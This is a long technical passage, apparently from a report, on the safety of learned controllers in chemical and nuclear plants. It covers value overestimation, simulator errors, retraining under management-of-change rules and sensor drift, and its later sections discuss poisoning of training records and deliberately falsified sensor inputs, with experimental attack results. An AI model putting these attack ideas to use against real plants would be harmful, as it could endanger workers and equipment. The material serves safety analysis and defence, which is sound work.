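Fitting can add an error of its own, even when the records and labels are sound. Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. They train the estimate towards this target:

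r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, γ discounts later rewards, *s′* is the next state, and the maximum is over every action *a′* available there. Operators will never have tried some of those actions. Suppose five untried valve movements are each worth 10 points, but the program estimates them at 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13. The errors average zero, but the formula uses the highest estimate, 13. The policy then learns to prefer that movement only because the program overestimated it. An agent training in a simulator would try the movement and discover the error, but one training on historical data can't try it until it is running the plant.

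Durkin and colleagues use a method that evaluates only actions found in the records, and add a second network that corrects the chosen action before it reaches the reactor. The learned controllers settled away from the target and performed worse near it without the correction, but could outperform conventional control in simulation once it was added. The training data also came from a simulator, with 100 runs each for start-up and two kinds of product change, so start-up was as well represented as either of the other tasks. An archive from a plant that starts up twice a year would be a much harder test because it would contain few examples of start-up.

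### Training in a simulator

A simulator avoids much of this because it can produce a thousand start-ups, store every reading without compression and try each valve separately. The quality of the data then depends on the equations and constants that engineers put into the simulator. The Yokkaichi controller was trained on simulated data. If deposits had fouled the real reboiler and it transferred less heat than the design information stated, every simulated run would have contained the same error.

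Durkin and colleagues prefer historical data partly because, they argue, accurate dynamic simulators are expensive to build and maintain, and real chemical processes behave in ways that are difficult to capture. Their own simulated reactor, for example, assumes perfect mixing and constant density, and ignores the way the liquid thickens as polymer builds up. Thick liquid generally passes heat to a cooling jacket less readily, so a policy trained on this reactor could rely on cooling that a real one would not provide. These simplifications are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but they would become hazards if someone used the same simulator to train a controller for a plant.

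The upper limit on the coolant temperature is 350 K in the paper's text but 355 K in one of its tables, so anyone rebuilding the simulator from the paper would have to guess which is right. Even this small discrepancy matters because the reactor operates only 10 to 15 K below a runaway.

Engineers can compare a simulator-trained policy with past operating data, as they did at Yokkaichi. This check can expose errors in the simulator's physics only under conditions that the data covers. If the historian or the cleaning rule has removed start-ups from the data, the check will not show that the simulator models start-up incorrectly.

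### Deliberate poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data so that the model learns something its owners did not intend. An attacker who manipulates inputs by falsifying live measurements has to keep doing so, but poisoned records can affect a controller long after the attacker has lost access. Altering a simulator's constants or reward could cause the same harm.

Records of rare conditions are the most exposed to tampering. If an archive holds a million records and 0.5% of them come from start-ups, a change to 500 of those records affects one start-up record in ten but only one record in 2,000 overall, so summary statistics for the whole archive would hardly change. Plants can limit who may edit the archive and the simulator, keep a log of changes, and compare the training set with a protected copy. The comparison would also reveal accidental damage, such as a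 cleaning rule that removes valid data, so it is useful even if nobody expects an attack.

### Why retraining undermines an earlier analysis

A hazard analysis done before retraining describes a policy that no longer runs the plant, but some of its findings still hold. UCA-1, the command to open the waste-heat valve further when the level is already low, remains unsafe however often the policy is retrained, because the danger comes from the tower and not from the policy. For the same reason, a HAZOP entry that describes what happens when the level is too high remains valid.

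Analysts' conclusions about the controller's behaviour do not carry over when it is retrained. They may have judged from months of tests that the old policy never opened the valve at a low level, but the new policy has not been through those tests. Safeguards can also depend on the old version. For example, Shorthill and colleagues reject doubtful predictions using a score that depends on the training data, so a threshold chosen for the old network may be too lenient for the new one.

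Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, provide a way to sort such changes. They studied systems that alter their own behaviour during operation, and they classify each alteration by what analysts can show about it in advance:

- Type 0 does not affect any safety-critical function.
- Type I selects from a fixed set of options that analysts have shown to be safe in all operating conditions.
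- Type II also selects from a fixed set, but some options are safe only in certain conditions, which the system must check first.
- Type III uses options that nobody has defined in advance or shown to be safe at design time, so someone or something must assess them during operation.

Switching a tower between two approved policies, one for summer and one for winter, is a Type I or Type II change. Switching to a policy with newly fitted weights (the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output) resembles a Type III change, because the analysts could not have examined that policy during their analysis.

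Retraining only partly resembles the changes that concern Diemert and Weber, which a system makes by itself while running. At many plants, engineers would retrain the model on a separate computer, which gives them time to examine the new version before installing it. They lose this advantage if they treat installation as routine maintenance.

Diemert and Weber also argue that earlier methods for self-adaptive systems examined the part that does the work but not the part that makes the changes. In their control structure, both appear. The tower's diagram would need the engineers and their training software above the learned controller, with performance data going up to them and new versions coming down. An analyst could then write an entry about retraining in the ordinary format:

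> UCA-2: The engineers [source] provide [type] a command to install a retrained policy [command] while that policy controls the level in start-up less accurately than the one it replaces [context]. [H-1]

This only requires drawing one more box on the diagram, with no new theory. The next step would be to ask why competent engineers might give such a command, and one likely answer is that their test results supported it.

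### A better average and a worse start-up

The figures in this example are invented. A plant uses a model to predict a column's temperature, and its controller acts on the prediction. Start-up makes up 0.5% of the records. Engineers retrain the model on good data and compare the average errors:

| | Normal running (99.5%) | Start-up (0.5%) | All records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.0°C | 3°C | 2.01°C |
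| New model | 1.5°C | 9°C | 1.54°C |

The last column is a weighted average, which for the new model is 0.995 × 1.5 + 0.005 × 9 = 1.54. The update cut this average error by almost a quarter but tripled the error during start-up.

Even an absurdly large start-up error could go unnoticed in the overall average. Given the new model's accuracy in normal running, its start-up error would have to reach about 102°C before its overall average error was as high as the old model's.

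Reporting the start-up error separately would expose the problem, though less reliably than it seems. If the historian stores one reading a minute, 0.5% of a year is 2,628 readings, or about 44 hours, which is perhaps two start-ups of 22 hours each. Engineers often set aside a random tenth of their records for testing. The test set would then contain about 263 start-up readings, all from the same two start-ups as the training data and many only a minute away from a reading used in training. The new model might pass this test and still fail on the third start-up, after a colder night or with a different crew. Holding back one entire start-up would be a better test, but it would leave only one for training. A simulator or an older archive may be the plant's only source of more start-up data.

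A bad update of this kind can happen even when the data are correct and the software works properly. The program reduced the average error, as the engineers had specified.

### When a controller produces its successor's data

Once a learned controller runs the plant, its decisions shape the data for the next round of training. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a similar problem with conventional controllers at a sugar mill. Engineers had collected data while the mill's first controllers were running, and these data were poorly suited to building a model that was accurate for the fastest disturbances the final controller would have to correct. Changing the controller also changed the character of the data so much that the earlier experiments were no longer suitable for further modelling.

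The effect can build up over several versions of a learned controller. For example, the first policy for a tower might learn from years of manual operation, when the liquid level varied widely and operators corrected it in various ways. The policy then holds the level within a narrow band, and the historian compresses these nearly flat readings more heavily than the old ones because straight lines fit them well. If the engineers train each new version on the latest three years of data, the last manually operated hours drop out of the training set after three years. The next policy learns almost entirely from a tower already under good control, and has few examples of how to recover one that is not.

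Retraining on records collected under an earlier policy can also preserve that policy's mistakes. Suppose the first policy wrongly learned that opening the steam valve is harmful when the feed is cold. It never opens the valve in that condition, so the new records contain no case in which opening it worked. A second policy trained on those records may repeat the mistake, or it may assign the untried action an arbitrary value, because no data constrain the estimate.

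Keeping the old data helps, as long as the plant itself has not changed too much. Engineers can also disturb the process on purpose. *Data Quality Over Quantity* recommends agreeing with plant staff on a step test, in which they move one input by a set amount and watch the response. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* notes that control suffers during such experiments. Never running them keeps the process steadier but leaves the next controller with less to learn from.

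### Does a new model count as a change to the plant?

Process plants have a procedure, called management of change, for modifications that might undo a hazard analysis. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires it in paragraph (l) of 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. The standard covers processes with more than set quantities of listed chemicals, and most processes with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas in one place. A large butadiene tower in Texas would probably qualify. OSHA has no jurisdiction over the one at Yokkaichi, but Japan separately requires companies to plan updates.

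Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect a covered process. Before any change, those procedures must address five points:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any modifications to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it

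Employers must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed part of the process starts up.

The standard exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as one that "satisfies the design specification", so fitting a new pump of the same specification does not need a review. For a learned controller, the question is whether new weights in otherwise unchanged software also count as a replacement in kind.

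One can reasonably argue that retraining the software is like replacing a pump with an identical one. The program code, inputs, outputs and valve limits are all the same. If the design specification requires only software that reads certain sensors and holds the level within 5% of its target, the retrained version may fully meet it. An engineer could add that OSHA's guidance on the standard lets operators act flexibly within established limits of temperature, pressure and flow, and that the new policy stays within the same limits.

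The second half of that argument is weak, because the guidance is about how people operate the equipment they have, and retraining changes the equipment. The same guidance, which is not mandatory, lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes, along with changes to alarms and interlocks. OSHA's training handout *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion in the Scope* also includes controls and computerised systems. None of these documents mentions trained models. But the weights in a learned controller determine how the controller responds, as written rules do in an ordinary program. If an engineer rewrote those rules so that a valve opened at a different level, few people would deny that this was a program revision, and retraining can have the same effect.

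In a letter of interpretation, OSHA (1996) explains that even an insignificant modification falls under management of change unless it is a replacement in kind. Whether a model update counts as one depends heavily on the design specification. If the specification identifies the approved version of the model, or sets a maximum error for start-up as well as normal running, a worse version cannot qualify. If it describes only the software's general function, almost any version can. The better reading of the rule is that new weights are a change, but a company that writes a vague specification has an argument for skipping the review.

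Even a company that accepts the stricter reading may not catch a bad update. The guidance allows a checklist, reviewed by an authorised person, for changes with minor and well-understood effects, and suggests a hazard evaluation for more complex or significant changes. Given the invented figures, an engineer could honestly describe the update as a modest improvement, from 2.01 to 1.54°C, and use the checklist. The required statement on safety and health would reveal the problem only if somebody asked for the start-up error.

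Frequent retraining is another difficulty. The standard requires employers to update and revalidate a process's hazard analysis at least every five years. A plant that retrains its controller monthly would install about 60 versions in that time. A full hazard evaluation of each would probably cost more than the retraining is worth, and a checklist that people fill in every month tends to become a formality. One compromise is to review the retraining procedure thoroughly once, including its data checks and separate error limits for each operating condition, and then quickly approve each version that passes the checks and stays within the limits. Versions that fail, or that follow a change to the plant or its sensors, would get a full review.

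That compromise still depends on holding each new version until it is approved. A controller that adjusts its own weights every hour would put each change into effect before anyone could consider the five points. The company could seek advance authorisation for the learning process as a single change with fixed limits, but it would then have to show that every policy the process could produce within those limits was safe. Diemert and Weber classify this situation as Type III, where the assessment has to take place while the plant is running.

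## Sensor drift

A learned controller can get worse even if its weights don't change, because the sensors that supply its inputs drift. *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of machine learning on small devices, lists ageing, temperature variation and mechanical stress as causes of drift.

*Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict* (Wen, 2023) gives formulas for the common sensor faults. The table below adapts four of them, where x(t) is the reading a healthy sensor would give at time t. The last row describes something that can look like a fault but is not one.

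| Condition | What the controller receives | Example for a level transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | x(t₀), the value when the fault began | Sends 50% all night |
| Bias | x(t) + Δ, with Δ constant | Reads 3 points high from the day of installation |
| Noise | x(t) + a random error | Jumps about around the true level |
| Drift | x(t) + e(t), with e changing over time | Reads 1 point high in March and 3 in September |
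| Real change in the process | x(t), which is correct | The level itself rises |

Sensor drift is hard to tell apart from a real change in the process because both appear as a smooth trend of plausible values. An operator needs other evidence, such as a reading from a second gauge. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *BALLAST* (2026) simulated worn actuators by altering a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside the plant, and found that the twin needed retraining once the wear passed about 15%. Retraining makes sense when the equipment has changed, but if only the sensor has changed, the remedy is to recalibrate it.

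The word "drift" causes confusion because machine-learning researchers also speak of "concept drift", a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the quantity it predicts. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists sensor degradation as one possible cause of concept drift, alongside ageing equipment, variable materials and new operating conditions. A paper on drift in plant models may therefore have little to do with sensors.

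### Drift in a conventional loop

Conventional controllers suffer from drift too. Suppose a level transmitter reads low by an amount b. The integral term of a PID controller keeps moving the valve until the error is zero, and the controller calculates that error from the reading. Once the loop settles:

true level − b = target, so true level = target + b

If the target is 50% and the transmitter reads 3 points low, the tower level settles at 53% while the control-room screen shows 50%. A high-level interlock that uses the same transmitter and is set to trip at 70% would trip at 73%.

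*Acoustic flow measurement optimizes power output at Rochester Gas and Electric* recounts that in the early 1980s the Ginna nuclear plant in New York State began to lose a little power a few months into each operating cycle. Engineers suspected that deposits were making the feedwater flow meters read high. The plant used those meters to calculate reactor power, so at an indicated 100% the reactor was producing less. According to EPRI's *Methods for Monitoring and Adjustment of Reactor Power Measurement Drift* (2007), many American reactors overestimated their power for the same reason between 1990 and 1996. An overestimate wastes money but keeps the reactor within its permitted power. EPRI also records underestimates, which could let a reactor exceed that limit.

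Wen simulates a worse outcome in a vessel that separates oil from gas. The level transmitter starts to read high, and after 500 seconds it shows 0.72 m while the operator's separate gauge shows about 0.42 m. The conventional controller closes the inlet valve and the operator opens it. The valve then breaks and sticks fully open, and the tank overflows 20 seconds later. Wen wrote the broken valve into the scenario, so the simulation cannot show how likely such an accident is, but it does show how drift can lead the operator and controller to act against each other.

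### What a learned controller adds

In a single PID loop, an error of b in the reading becomes an error of b in the level. A learned policy may combine many readings, y₁ to yₙ, into one valve position, f(y₁, …, yₙ). Small errors b₁ to bₙ then move the valve by roughly

(∂f/∂y₁)·b₁ + … + (∂f/∂yₙ)·bₙ

Each derivative measures how strongly the valve responds to one reading. In a neural network, the derivatives change with the state of the plant, so a thermometer that reads 2°C low might have no effect in normal running but move the valve a long way during start-up.

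The loop may also appear healthy while a sensor drifts. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a neural network calculates the best control setting from the measurements, and a conventional controller keeps the difference between the actual and calculated settings at zero. If a measurement drifts, the calculated setting changes and the conventional controller follows it. The difference stays at zero, so an engineer watching that number would see no sign of the drift.

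Plants normally set a calibration tolerance for each transmitter. For a single loop, an engineer can calculate directly how an error of that size affects the process. A learned policy does not come with a figure for this effect. Engineers could produce one by shifting each input in turn and recording how far the valve moves, but this would miss the combined effect of errors in several inputs, which can add up. With 20 inputs, each reading either high or low, there are more than a million combinations to test, and the results may differ between start-up and normal running.

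Retraining can hide drift or postpone its effects. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) describes daily or weekly retraining as a common response to slow process drift in soft sensors, which are models that estimate a quantity such as product purity from other measurements. If engineers retrain a soft sensor against laboratory samples, it learns to allow for a thermometer that reads 2°C low, and its estimates improve. When a technician later recalibrates the thermometer, the model continues to correct for an error that no longer exists. If the target values come from the drifting instrument itself, retraining builds its error into the model and removes the discrepancy between estimates and readings that might have exposed it.

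HAZOP teams routinely consider a sensor that reads high or low. For a conventional loop, that entry covers drift reasonably well, because a transmitter that reads 3 points low has the same effect whether the error took a night or a year to develop. For a learned controller, the team would also have to ask how far each input can drift within its normal range before the policy does something unsafe, and who would notice. STPA can also cover this question. For example, a loss scenario for UCA-1 could be that the level transmitter has drifted upwards by 6 points since its last calibration, so the policy receives a normal reading and opens the waste-heat valve while the tower is running low. Of the three plant studies, only the one by Shorthill and colleagues examined drift, by testing its effect on a trained network.

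### Idaho National Laboratory's filter

The network's two inputs are the coolant flow and the temperature in the upper plenum, the space above the core. Shorthill and colleagues count its estimate of fuel temperature as correct if it is within 10°C of the simulated value. Their filter, called Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation, scores each estimate by its closeness, K, to nearby training points. The formula for K is

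K = exp(−2D), where D = √[(Δ₁/s₁)² + (Δ₂/s₂)² + (Δ₃/s₃)²]

The three Δs are the differences in flow, plenum temperature and fuel temperature. Each s sets how quickly K falls as that quantity moves away from the training point. Designers choose an "interpolation length" for each quantity, and the program sets s so that K drops to 0.2 at half that length.

In the tests, the score was the average of K over three training points, and the filter rejected any estimate that scored below 0.5, a threshold the researchers call arbitrary. With an interpolation length of 20°C, K is 0.2 for a plenum reading 10°C away from an otherwise identical training point, and 0.5 for a reading about 4.3°C away.

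Before adding drift, the team tested the filter on 255 new accidents similar to those in the training set. It rejected all of the roughly 80,000 wrong estimates, along with 46,227 correct ones. When the researchers instead tuned the interpolation lengths on the training data, the filter let some wrong estimates through on the same test, about 500 according to the text, though the error rate in the accompanying table implies about 8,000. They recommend basing the lengths on human judgement rather than optimisation alone.

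The result is unclear for hotter accidents, where a mistake would matter most. The report lists 108,590 wrong estimates out of 510,000 without the filter and none with it, either accepted or rejected. A filter can only accept or reject an estimate, not correct it, so one of the two tables must be wrong. The tables therefore cannot establish that the filter caught those errors.

### The drift test

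The researchers then made the plenum temperature reading rise by an extra 0.1°C every second, first with the reactor running steadily and then during a loss-of-flow accident. In the steady case, the filter rejected every estimate that drift had pushed outside the 10°C band. The accident produced 2,001 estimates:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 315 | 376 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1,310 |

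The filter rejected all of the wrong estimates, which were almost two-thirds of the total, but it also rejected 54% of the correct ones. The control system would therefore have had to fall back on its conventional function 84% of the time, and that function might well need the same plenum reading and be affected by the same error.

Rejecting all 1,310 wrong estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation recorded ten steps a second and each estimate nearly repeats the one before. Together with the steady case, the result is closer to two successful trials than to 1,310.

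Shorthill and colleagues designed the filter for models without memory, whose output depends only on the current inputs. The Korean start-up network has memory, so it would need a different filter or an extended version of this one.

### How fast real sensors drift

The simulated drift of 0.1°C per second is 360°C per hour. Palmer, Skifton and colleagues (2022), in *Thermocouple Testing in Support of the AGR-5/6/7 Experiment*, measured drifts of about 2 to 4°C per 1,000 hours in specialised thermocouples held at 1,250°C, far hotter than the simulated plenum. The simulated drift was 90,000 to 180,000 times as fast. In a harsher test at up to 1,450°C, the readings of three thermocouples fell by an average of 85°C in 4,100 hours. The simulated drift was still more than 17,000 times as fast.

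Many sensors drift little. In *Aging of nuclear plant resistance temperature detectors*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 19 of 30 artificially aged temperature sensors stayed within 0.2°C, six had major calibration shifts and five failed. An earlier study, *Degradation of nuclear plant temperature sensors*, found short-term drifts of up to 1°C. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* cites reviews in which more than 90% of nuclear plant transmitters stayed within their calibration limits over a fuel cycle.

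These figures are less reassuring for a controller that uses many sensors than for a single sensor. If a policy takes inputs from 20 transmitters that drift independently, and each has a 95% chance of staying within its limits for a cycle, the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

The unrealistic speed of the drift does not in itself invalidate the Idaho test. The filter processes each set of readings separately, so it treats a 5°C error the same way whether the error took 50 seconds or 50 days to build up. But the speed affected which situations the team tested. The error started at zero and grew during the accident, reaching as much as 20°C if the drift lasted the full 200 seconds of a simulated run. A real sensor would already have drifted before the accident, and its error would stay nearly constant throughout. The test therefore never combined a large error with the first seconds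 of an accident, when the response to the failing pump begins.

### How a wrong reading could pass the filter

The test also covered only upward drift, which made the fuel seem hotter than it was. Real thermocouples often drift the other way. In *Effects of Fast-Neutron Irradiation on Sheathed Chromel/Alumel Thermocouples*, Herskovitz and Hubbell (1976) examined thermocouples from Experimental Breeder Reactor II, the reactor that the Idaho team simulated. They concluded that these sensors could read up to 15°F (8°C) low at 1,200°F, and some of their calibrations showed errors of up to 25°F (14°C). Thermocouples heated in a furnace without radiation read slightly high. The irradiated thermocouples sat in or beside the core, so sensors in the plenum would probably suffer less damage. Palmer and colleagues also found mainly downward drift in a furnace.

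A low reading can make a serious accident resemble a milder one that the network has already seen. This example uses invented figures:

| | Coolant flow | Plenum temperature | Fuel temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training point A | 300 kg/s | 530°C | 660°C |
| Training point B | 300 kg/s | 545°C | 675°C |
| True state of the reactor | 300 kg/s | 545°C | 675°C |
| What the filter receives | 300 kg/s | 530°C (sensor 15°C low) | 660°C (the network's estimate) |

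The network has returned exactly the answer it learned for those inputs. All three inputs match training point A, so K = 1 for that point, and training records taken a tenth of a second apart would easily include two more close neighbours. The filter accepts the estimate, although it is 15°C too low.

Both training points are plausible because the plenum takes time to heat up after the flow falls, so the same flow can occur with different temperatures. When the reactor runs steadily, the data vary less and a drifting reading soon stands out. The filter measures how closely a case resembles the training data, which is a good guide to accuracy only while the sensors are right. If a sensor reads low, an accident hotter than any in the training data could appear to fall within the range of that data, and the filter would then not reject it.

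Shorthill and colleagues assume that only one input drifts at a time. This is often reasonable, but one fault can affect several sensors. In December 1992, the NRC described Rosemount pressure transmitters that lost their internal oil very slowly through a failed seal. Their performance gradually deteriorated, the fault could go undetected in service, and several transmitters could fail from the same cause. In the simulated reactor, a flow reading that was too high and a plenum reading that was too low would both make a loss of flow look milder than it was. Two consistent errors like these would be harder for the filter to detect than either alone.

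Retraining could weaken the filter further if engineers add months of slightly drifted readings to the training set, because the filter would then be more likely to classify later drifted readings as normal.

### Correcting a model without knowing the cause

Research published in 2026 has made models quicker to adapt, but adapting is safe only if the cause of the prediction errors is correctly identified. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a digital twin of a 3D-printing (additive manufacturing) process. When its predictions get worse, the program fine-tunes the model on recent data. It once did this when the researchers had introduced no disturbance, because the nozzle had risen above the heights covered by most of the recent data. The predictions then improved. The method does not distinguish a change in the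 inputs from a change in how the process responds to them. This worked when the nozzle really had moved, but with a drifting transmitter the same procedure could fit the model to the sensor's error.

*Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) tries to identify the cause of a soft sensor's error before correcting it. A large language model reads shift logs, maintenance records and a few process signals, then estimates whether the error more likely comes from a biased measurement or from a change in the process, such as a different load. The system applies a limited correction to the soft sensor's output and leaves the validated model unchanged. The limit is a sensible precaution because it caps the harm from a wrong diagnosis. But the method needs usable records, and transmitter drift that nobody has noticed will not appear in the shift log.

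Automatic correction may recover only part of the accuracy lost to drift. In *Learning to Transmit* (2026), researchers added a steadily growing offset to temperatures from a Chicago weather station. When the offset grew by 0.05°C per step, a learned predictor's average error roughly doubled. A version that continually refitted itself reduced that error by 12 to 18%, which would still leave it more than 1.6 times as high as without drift.

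An independent measurement helps more directly. *What changes after deployment?* describes a pressure sensor that learns its correction from occasional reference measurements. Plants can also compare sensors with one another. AMS's *Online Calibration Monitoring*, a supplier's account, reports that the NRC approved its statistical method for finding drifting transmitters in 2021, and that nearly half of US nuclear plants had contracted for it by 2025. Comparison works best when the sensors do not share a fault like the Rosemount oil leak.

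*Online Sensor Calibration Assessment in Nuclear Power Systems* notes that nuclear plants recalibrate safety-related sensors about every 18 to 24 months, and other sensors less often. A learned controller that improves efficiency may have no formal safety role, so many of its inputs could come from the sensors that technicians check least often. An analyst would need to list every input the controller uses, with its calibration interval and the largest error the controller can tolerate in it.

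## Deliberate manipulation of the controller's inputs

In input manipulation, someone deliberately falsifies the measurements that a running controller receives. The waste-heat valve may respond the same way whether a level reading has drifted 6 points high on its own or an intruder has raised it by 6 points. But an intruder can choose which readings to falsify, by how much and when.

Data poisoning happens earlier, before anyone has designed the controller, as *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) explains.

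An ordinary network intrusion may leave every measurement accurate. In 2021 the Swiss chemical and drug manufacturer Siegfried halted production at several sites after malware entered its office IT systems, according to Chemical Processing's *When the Process Hazard Is the Network*. It stopped production because it could not yet confirm its systems were sound, and the article mentions no false readings. Wen simulated five kinds of cyberattack on a stirred-tank reactor, and only one falsified a sensor reading. The others changed the controller's target, falsified its command to the equipment, blocked signals or delayed them.

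### Why separate safeguards can fail together

HAZOP teams commonly set aside any scenario that needs two unrelated failures at once, which they call "double jeopardy". Layer of protection analysis multiplies the failure probabilities of separate safeguards. Both practices are reasonable for accidents with independent causes.

Suppose the controller's level reading, the high-level alarm and the operator's display each have a 1 in 100 chance of being badly wrong at a given moment. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong together is one in a million. But if all three signals cross the same network, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an intruder is altering all of them, the chance is at least 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher. Even if each of the three estimates is correct, multiplying them understates the risk because an intruder can make the errors occur together.

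Accidental failures can also have shared causes, like the oil leak in the Rosemount transmitters, and engineers have ways to allow for them. An intruder can deliberately make the false readings agree. If the controller, the alarm and the screen all receive the same false level of 50%, the operator sees no discrepancy to investigate. The intruder can also wait for start-up, or for a day when technicians have switched off an interlock to test it.

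*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) cites the Stuxnet malware as evidence that an attack on industrial controllers can physically destroy nuclear equipment. Analysts who studied the code found that it also replayed recorded normal readings, which hid the damage from the plant's staff. The plant's controllers were conventional, so the hazard does not depend on machine learning.

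Plant drawings can make safeguards look more independent than they are. Chemical Processing warns that layers shown as separate on a piping diagram may share a digital pathway. STPA is less prone to this mistake because it does not multiply probabilities, and an analyst only has to show that a scenario could lead to the hazard.

### What a learned controller adds

Falsified readings can mislead any feedback controller, which is why *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) describes chemical processes as sensitive to them. Conventional controllers can also have hidden weaknesses. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulated a falsified level sensor on a four-tank process and compared two mathematical forms of a conventional controller. The optimised form suppressed the effect on one of the controller's two outputs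 but slightly amplified it on the other. Engineers can calculate such effects from the controller's equations.

A learned controller may have many more inputs, which helps an adversary. As with drift, the valve moves by roughly the sum of the small errors in the readings, each multiplied by the derivative ∂f/∂y for that reading.

Accidental errors vary in sign, so they partly cancel. An adversary who knows the derivatives can choose each sign so that every term pushes the valve the same way. If all the errors have size b, the total is then

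b·(|∂f/∂y₁| + … + |∂f/∂yₙ|)

When the n derivatives are equal in size, this total is n times the effect of a single error, whereas errors with random signs typically add up to only about √n times that effect. The two multiples are 20 and about 4.5 for 20 inputs, and 1,664 and about 41 for 1,664 inputs.

This arithmetic applies to any controller that adds up many readings, including a simple linear one, but a PID loop usually has only one measurement. For a neural network, an engineer would have to search for the worst combination separately in each operating condition. A specification that sets only an average error and a permitted range for each input would not reveal the weakness.

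### Experiments with falsified inputs

Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, measured the effect on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use as a benchmark. They trained three neural networks to recognise normal operation and 28 types of fault. Each network received the readings of 52 sensors over 32 time steps, or 1,664 values. The networks classified unaltered data correctly 89 to 91% of the time.

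The team then shifted the values by up to a set fraction of each sensor's standard deviation. This table gives the accuracy of one network, which scored 0.89 on unaltered data:

| Largest shift, in standard deviations | Random shifts | Shifts calculated to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

For a temperature with a standard deviation of 2°C, the smallest shift is 0.03°C, which no operator would notice. It caused harm only when the signs were chosen deliberately. At the largest shift, random noise did almost as much damage as deliberately chosen signs, so an analyst could find that weakness without considering an adversary.

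The calculated shifts altered all 52 sensor readings at every time step, which would require extensive access. However, Pozdnyakov and colleagues found that an attacker who had seen only a network's inputs and outputs could do about as much harm as one who knew its internal workings, so keeping the weights secret is weak protection.

Training one network on a wide range of falsified examples made it more robust to attack but cut its accuracy on normal data from 0.90 to 0.77, more than doubling its error rate. Combining milder training with rounding the readings kept the accuracy at 0.89 but protected less well against some of the larger calculated shifts.

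Other experiments on the same simulated plant suggest that deception can be much harder. In *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, fooling two neural networks that detect cyberattacks took changes equal to 60% and 111% of the original sample. This study checked that the altered sample still represented an anomaly, while Pozdnyakov and colleagues only needed the network's classification to change. Getting one fault mistaken for another is probably easier than hiding a serious upset. On data from a water-treatment testbed, *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) found that inputs altered to escape detection sometimes lost their intended physical effect.

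Roy and colleagues trained four neural networks to predict pressure and flow throughout a simulated heat exchanger of a kind studied for advanced reactors. The 102 inputs were the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall. The predictions were normally off by about 1.5%. The researchers then altered very few inputs, rather than all of them slightly. Changing a single input, within physical limits, raised the error above 20% in 52 to 71% of the test cases, depending on the network. Random changes of the same size almost never raised it that far.

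With three altered inputs, the error exceeded 30% in 94.5% of cases for the most vulnerable network and in 13.1% for the least vulnerable. All four networks had scored nearly the same in ordinary accuracy tests, so a buyer who compared only those scores could not have known which to avoid.

The successful single-input changes also passed a check for values unusually far from the average. That check was weak for this benchmark because the heat flux varies smoothly along the wall. Comparing each point with its neighbours would probably have exposed a single altered value.

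These networks diagnose or predict, so they cause harm only if an operator or a controller acts on their output. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) tested learned controllers in a simulated smart-energy system. Falsified observations had significant effects, which varied with the type of controller and its training. Keeping the changes small made them hard to detect. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) describes learned voltage controllers for power grids as highly vulnerable to cyberattack, and proposes exposing them to falsified states during training. Power systems differ from distillation towers, but both papers concern reinforcement learning, the training method used at Yokkaichi.

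### From a simulator to a real plant

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tests whether simulator results hold on real equipment. It applies the same kinds of falsification to data from the Tennessee Eastman simulator and from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. It then runs 11 anomaly detectors, each set to flag at most 0.1% of normal readings. At one reading every 30 seconds, that allows about three false alarms a day.

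The table shows the percentage of falsified readings that the best detector of each kind flagged, for moderately severe falsifications:

| Falsification | Simulator, classical statistics | Simulator, neural network | Sodium loop, classical statistics | Sodium loop, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related readings moved together | 100% | 41% | 100% | 2% |
| Slow drift with gaps in the data | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
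| False oscillation in flow | 100% | 34% | 6% | 1% |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The neural detectors did far worse on the real loop. Classical methods still worked in five of the six cases they had caught on the simulator, including one in which the false readings kept their normal physical relationships. Coordinated false readings can therefore sometimes be detected.

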